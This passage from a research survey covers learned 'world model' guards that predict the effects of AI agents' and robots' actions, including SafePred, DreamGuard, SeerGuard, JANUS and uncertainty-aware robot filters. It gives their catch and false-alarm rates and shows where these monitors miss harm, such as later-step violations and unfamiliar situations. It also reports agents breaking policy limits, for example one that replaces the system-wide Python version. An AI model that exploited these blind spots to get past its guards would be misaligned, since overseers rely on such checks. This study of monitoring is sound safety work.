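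In the 2026 plan, Ammann acknowledges that it may not be feasible to find an explicit formula that proves stability for a physical system such as a power grid controlled by a neural network. She is interested in neural certificates as an alternative. These serve the same purpose as the function $V$ for the Lorenz system, but engineers train a neural network to act as the function instead of deriving it by hand. A separate program then looks for states where the certificate's conditions fail, and any it finds are used to search for a better certificate.

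This loop resembles counterexample-guided refinement, but it improves the proof and leaves the world model unchanged. Checking a neural certificate still means verifying a neural network over every relevant state, which can be very hard when the network has many inputs. A national grid has thousands of variables, so engineers would probably have to combine certificates for many smaller parts.

### Predictive guards for computer agents

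Computer agents are the most open-ended of these cases that researchers have tested. Several groups have built guards that use a learned world model to predict the consequences of an action before the agent takes it. None of these guards computes a sound bound, but their error rates give some idea of how accurate current models of computer use are.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, to set up a programming project, changes the version of Python that the whole computer relies on. The project runs, but other programs that need the old version break, and repairing the damage may require reinstalling the system. A guard that judges only the current step would probably approve the change.

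SafePred uses a language model to predict, in words, what the screen will show next and how an action will affect the rest of the task. It compares both predictions with a list of safety policies and sends risky actions back for revision. Chen and colleagues avoid simulating several steps in a row because they consider it unreliable. On one benchmark, SafePred raised the share of tasks that complied with the policies from 55% to 98%.

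SafePred labeled individual steps as safe or unsafe with 90.6% accuracy and raised false alarms on 4.5% of the safe steps. The best guard without prediction was 89.5% accurate, so prediction added little on this test. A 4.5% false alarm rate is also high for long tasks, because if false alarms were independent, SafePred would interrupt about 60% of harmless 20-step tasks at least once.

*DreamGuard* (2026) tested SafePred on other benchmarks, counting whole runs instead of single steps, and found much worse results. It compared SafePred with its own new guard, which uses a small recurrent network to track risk as it builds up and takes about 0.025 seconds per check.

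| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: unsafe runs caught | SafePred: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

DreamGuard's developers trained it on SafetyDrift, tested it on separate runs from that benchmark, and did not adjust it for the other three benchmarks. They set its alarm thresholds with a statistical method that limits false alarms, but the limit holds only for runs like those used to set the thresholds. The guard also stepped in before the first hazardous action less often on unfamiliar tasks, in 34.8% of unsafe runs on ASSE-Security compared with 96.3% on SafetyDrift.

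Results on phones are similar. *SeerGuard* (2026) presents a model that takes a phone's screen and a proposed tap and describes what will happen next. It correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people. In a separate test, it judged 204 complete recorded runs, half of them unsafe. It caught 79.4% of the unsafe runs, but its precision of 66.4% implies that it also flagged about 40% of the safe ones.

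Better prediction did not always mean better detection of risk. In the same tests, a model trained specifically to predict phone screens did so more accurately than the general model it was built from (71.4% to 70.2%), but it was less accurate at identifying unsafe runs (65.2% to 68.1%). Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives a reason to expect this. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but a safety engineer needs to know what happens to a particular vehicle when visibility gets worse, and when the assumptions behind its approval no longer hold. Models built for prediction usually do not represent those assumptions explicitly.

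### Later consequences

The guards are less reliable when harm comes several steps after the action. *JANUS* (2026) trains a guard to summarise how a task is likely to continue and then judge whether it is safe. Across three benchmarks, attacks succeeded in an average of 43% of cases without a guard. With one, the average fell to 28.0% when the guard saw only the first quarter of each task, 17.5% when it saw half, and 7.2% when it saw all the steps so far at every point in the task.

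The same study tested how much of the remaining failure came from poor forecasts. When the guard had to judge without writing a forecast, 12.3% of attacks succeeded. When it received a summary of what actually happened next, 5.2% still succeeded. Forecasting helped, but most of the remaining failures would have persisted even with perfect forecasts, so refining only the predictions would soon stop helping.

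Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested seven prediction models in November. Several detected a much smaller share of risky actions beyond the first step, even when their overall accuracy hardly changed. This can happen because most actions are harmless. If 5% of actions are risky, a model that never gives a warning is 95% accurate.

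They also let four models act as agents, first without a guard and then with one that blocked actions it predicted to be unsafe. Each model also made the guard's predictions for its own agent. They scored the digital tasks from 0 to 100 for how well the agents respected limits on tools and information. For the simulated household tasks, the table gives the share that agents completed with confirmed safety.

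| Model | Digital tasks, no guard | Digital tasks, guard | Household tasks, no guard | Household tasks, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

The guard improved every score on the digital tasks but only one on the household tasks. With the guard, the models had to process about six times as much text on the digital tasks and about three times as much on the household tasks.

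Zhao and colleagues then changed the guard's feedback to the Qwen agent on the digital tasks. When they replaced its explanations with irrelevant text, the safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5 points. When they reversed its predictions, so that it approved actions it had predicted to be dangerous and blocked those it had predicted to be safe, the safety score reached 90.1 but task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. An agent that completes few tasks has few chances to break a rule, so a high safety score is weak evidence that a guard predicts the consequences of actions correctly.

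In another version, the guard ran each proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and reported what happened. This removes most of the uncertainty about the next step, although it can reveal only the violations that the copy's checks cover. The safety score was 84.7, no better than the 85.1 with ordinary predictions. For this agent, the uncertainty that mattered most was probably not about the next step. Some violations came later in the task, after actions that had passed the check.

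### Robots in unfamiliar situations

A learned model can also wrongly predict a safe outcome. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a simulated car, but left out examples of the car entering one dangerous area. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove in, it showed the car suddenly reappearing somewhere safe. A guard that relied on this prediction would approve the manoeuvre.

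Seo and colleagues' remedy is to treat unfamiliar situations as failures. They train several predictors on the same data and measure how much the predictors disagree about each possible move. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the guard counts the move as unsafe, as if the model had predicted a crash. The guard also works out an alternative policy that keeps the robot away from both known hazards and unfamiliar situations. They tested this in simulation and on a real robot arm, including a game of Jenga, in which a player removes blocks from a tower without toppling it. They report that the guard detected potential hazards early and reliably proposed safe moves in familiar situations.

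This resembles a sound overapproximation in that ignorance leads to refusal instead of approval, but it is not sound, since all the predictors may agree and still be wrong. The statistical guarantee covers only familiar moves, which the guard correctly recognises with a chosen probability. It does not limit how many unfamiliar moves the guard mistakes for familiar ones, because nobody has examples of them to calibrate with. The method works best when a robot can do its job using only familiar moves. A general-purpose agent whose users keep giving it new kinds of work would either face frequent refusals or need new training data for each kind.
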